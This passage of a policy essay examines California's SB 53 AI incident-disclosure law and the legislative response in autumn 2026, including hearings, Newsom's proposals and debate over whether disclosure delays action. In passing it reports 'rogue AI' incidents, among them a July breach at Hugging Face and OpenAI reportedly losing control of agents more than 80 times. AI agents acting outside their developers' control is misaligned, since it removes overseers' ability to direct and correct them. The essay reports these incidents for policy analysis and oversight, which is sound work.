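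OpenAI never suggested using perplexity alone, and Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objections are still good reasons not to use perplexity as a legal limit. It would work better as a warning sign, so that if perplexity on a secret text fell much faster than usual, officials could bring forward a full evaluation. Companies would gain little by gaming a measure that only prompted further scrutiny. OpenAI has also left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

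### What lawmakers cited in the autumn of 2026

SB 53's supporters expected its filings to inform later laws. Autumn 2026 was an early test of that expectation, because lawmakers had suddenly become very interested in AI safety.

On 4 September the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to negotiate a shared framework for the pace of development, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They cited as evidence the Hugging Face breach, which the public knew about because Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced it. Governor Newsom gave the same reason for his own plans, saying in an interview, "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this," as quoted in California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026).

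On 18 September Newsom ordered two agencies, one of them Cal OES, to recommend changes to state law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes the panic after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans". Two days before the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter that relied on the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts".

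The hearings that followed drew on the same kinds of sources. A Senate subcommittee discussed the July breach on 30 September. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents, and that several senators agreed. On 5 October, the New York City Council heard from people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from staff the companies sent to reassure it, according to *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (Associated Press, 2026). Later that month, California legislators questioned company executives and experts (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

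Nobody in these accounts appears to have cited a mandatory filing. The information came from voluntary company statements, a victim, outside evaluators and people who had resigned. Because the filings are confidential, the lack of citations is weaker evidence than it looks that they went unused. Cal OES may have used some of them in its recommendations without saying so. Official questions did produce an important admission, as OpenAI reportedly told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but this came out through the attorney general's investigation and lawsuit rather than a mandatory filing.

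SB 53 did not cover the year's most famous incident, and that gap influenced the debate. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called it a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. On 18 November, Newsom published his advisers' recommendations, which included expanding the kinds of incident that must be reported and shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters also lists licences for auditors, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and a state power to shut down a dangerous model when its developer will not act. The advisers also recommended that companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which no state law now requires.

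### Does disclosure delay action?

Critics say that politicians ask for studies and transparency when they want to avoid deciding. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* made this complaint about the 2025 California Report, which hardly discussed companies' liability for harm. The article predicted that liability legislation would stall until at least 2026 and accused Governor Newsom of delaying it for two years, intentionally or not.

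The history of SB 1047 supports the critics. In 2024 Newsom vetoed the bill, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Two years later he asked his agencies how to require outside evaluators and a kill switch. If SB 1047 had become law, California might have had both before the July breach.

Defenders reply that nobody could point to such an incident in 2024. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state must not wait for a catastrophe, but he also worried about holding back useful innovation, and many people in the industry agreed with him. By autumn 2026, far more of them accepted outside evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues see disclosure as a way to supply such evidence.

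Evidence clearly changed the politics, but very little of it became public through SB 53. The argument for disclosure therefore supports disclosure in general better than it supports the law California passed. If the law's definition of an incident had covered the breach, the state would have received a dated official account within 15 days. Instead, lawmakers had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

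Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said on 23 November that he had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. That deadline would fall on 23 December, nine days before Cal OES's first annual report is due. If the legislature keeps to that schedule after it returns on 7 December, it will rewrite the incident rules before it has read any report on how they worked. The public evidence is already so strong that waiting for the report would be hard to justify.

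A disclosure law causes less delay if it requires someone to respond. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the US transportation secretary, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for rejecting any part of it. California could put the same duty in the new bill by requiring the governor to answer each annual report from Cal OES by the end of March.
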